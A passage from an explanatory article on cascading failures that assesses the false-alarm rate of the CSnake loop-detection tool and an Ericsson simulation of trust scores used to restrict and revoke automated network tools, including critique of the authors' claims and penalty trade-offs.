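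Most of CSnake's reports are false alarms. The researchers judged 17 of the 121 reported groups of loops (14%) to be real, counting two bugs twice because they occurred in both versions of HDFS. When they allowed at most one slowdown per loop, the tool reported 54 groups, of which 16 (30%) were real. Many of the false reports described ordinary competition between heavy reading and writing, which the developers knew about and accepted. In others, a loop ran more often, but the program already had a limit that kept this harmless.

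A precision of 14% is acceptable here because a false report only takes an engineer some time to read, but it would be terrible for a system that shuts down servers. CSnake needs access to the source code or compiled program, and currently supports only software that runs on the Java virtual machine. An empty report doesn't prove that a system has no loops, since CSnake can only link effects that existing tests produce.

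### When containment has its own false alarms

Stopping a cascade often means restricting components that haven't failed yet, including some that never would have. Sharma and colleagues, engineers at Ericsson, used a simulation published in July 2026 to estimate how often this happens. In their proposed system, each network tool has a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls if its recommendations drift or the network performs worse after its changes. A tool whose score stays below 50 for a day is restricted to reading data. If the score then falls below 20, the system can revoke the tool completely after at least four more hours.

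When a tool loses points, the tools that depend on it lose points too. The penalty halves at each step and stops after three, so when one tool loses 18 points, tools one, two and three steps away lose 9, 4.5 and 2.25. These limits keep penalties from spreading indefinitely, but a tool can still lose points for a fault that did not affect it. In 200 test runs, the system restricted 91.7% of the tools that had degraded. Of all the tools it restricted to contain a cascade, 31.7% had not degraded.

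One cause of false restrictions was double counting. A bad update can make a tool's recommendations drift and the network's performance drop within the same minute, and a simple sum penalises the tool for both. The researchers' system counts only the larger penalty if both come from the same action:

| Result | All penalties added | Linked penalties counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per event | 18.7 points | 14.2 points |
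| Unnecessary changes of status per event | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Restricted tools that had not degraded | 38.9% | 31.7% |
| Spurious revocations | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Sharma and colleagues defend the remaining false restrictions, arguing that a degraded tool left unrestricted can harm live phone and data services, while a restricted tool can still read data and other tools can do its work. By the action threshold, 68.3% precision is enough if restricting a degraded tool prevents at least 46% as much harm as restricting a healthy one causes. If they are right about the relative harms, the restrictions are clearly worthwhile.

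They call false restrictions "self-correcting", but under their own rules a restricted tool normally needs an operator's approval to recover, so mistakes would add to someone's review queue. They also write that no unnecessary revocations occurred, which is consistent with the 1.8% only if "unnecessary" is defined more narrowly. The 31.7% depends on how they set up the simulation, in which each tool that a cascade reached had a 30% chance of developing its own fault. The share in a real network could be much higher or lower.

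Changing the strength of the penalties doesn't remove the trade-off. When 90% of the penalty passes to the next tool instead of 10%, the share of restrictions that are false falls from 37% to 19.5%. But the system also restricts more tools, so the number of false restrictions rises from about 0.07 to 0.12 per event. An operator who looks only at the percentage would think the stronger penalties do less harm.

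The defence also depends on other tools being available to take over. If one fault leads the system to restrict every tool that can do a certain job, none is left to do it, so this system also needs a minimum number of tools that stay available.
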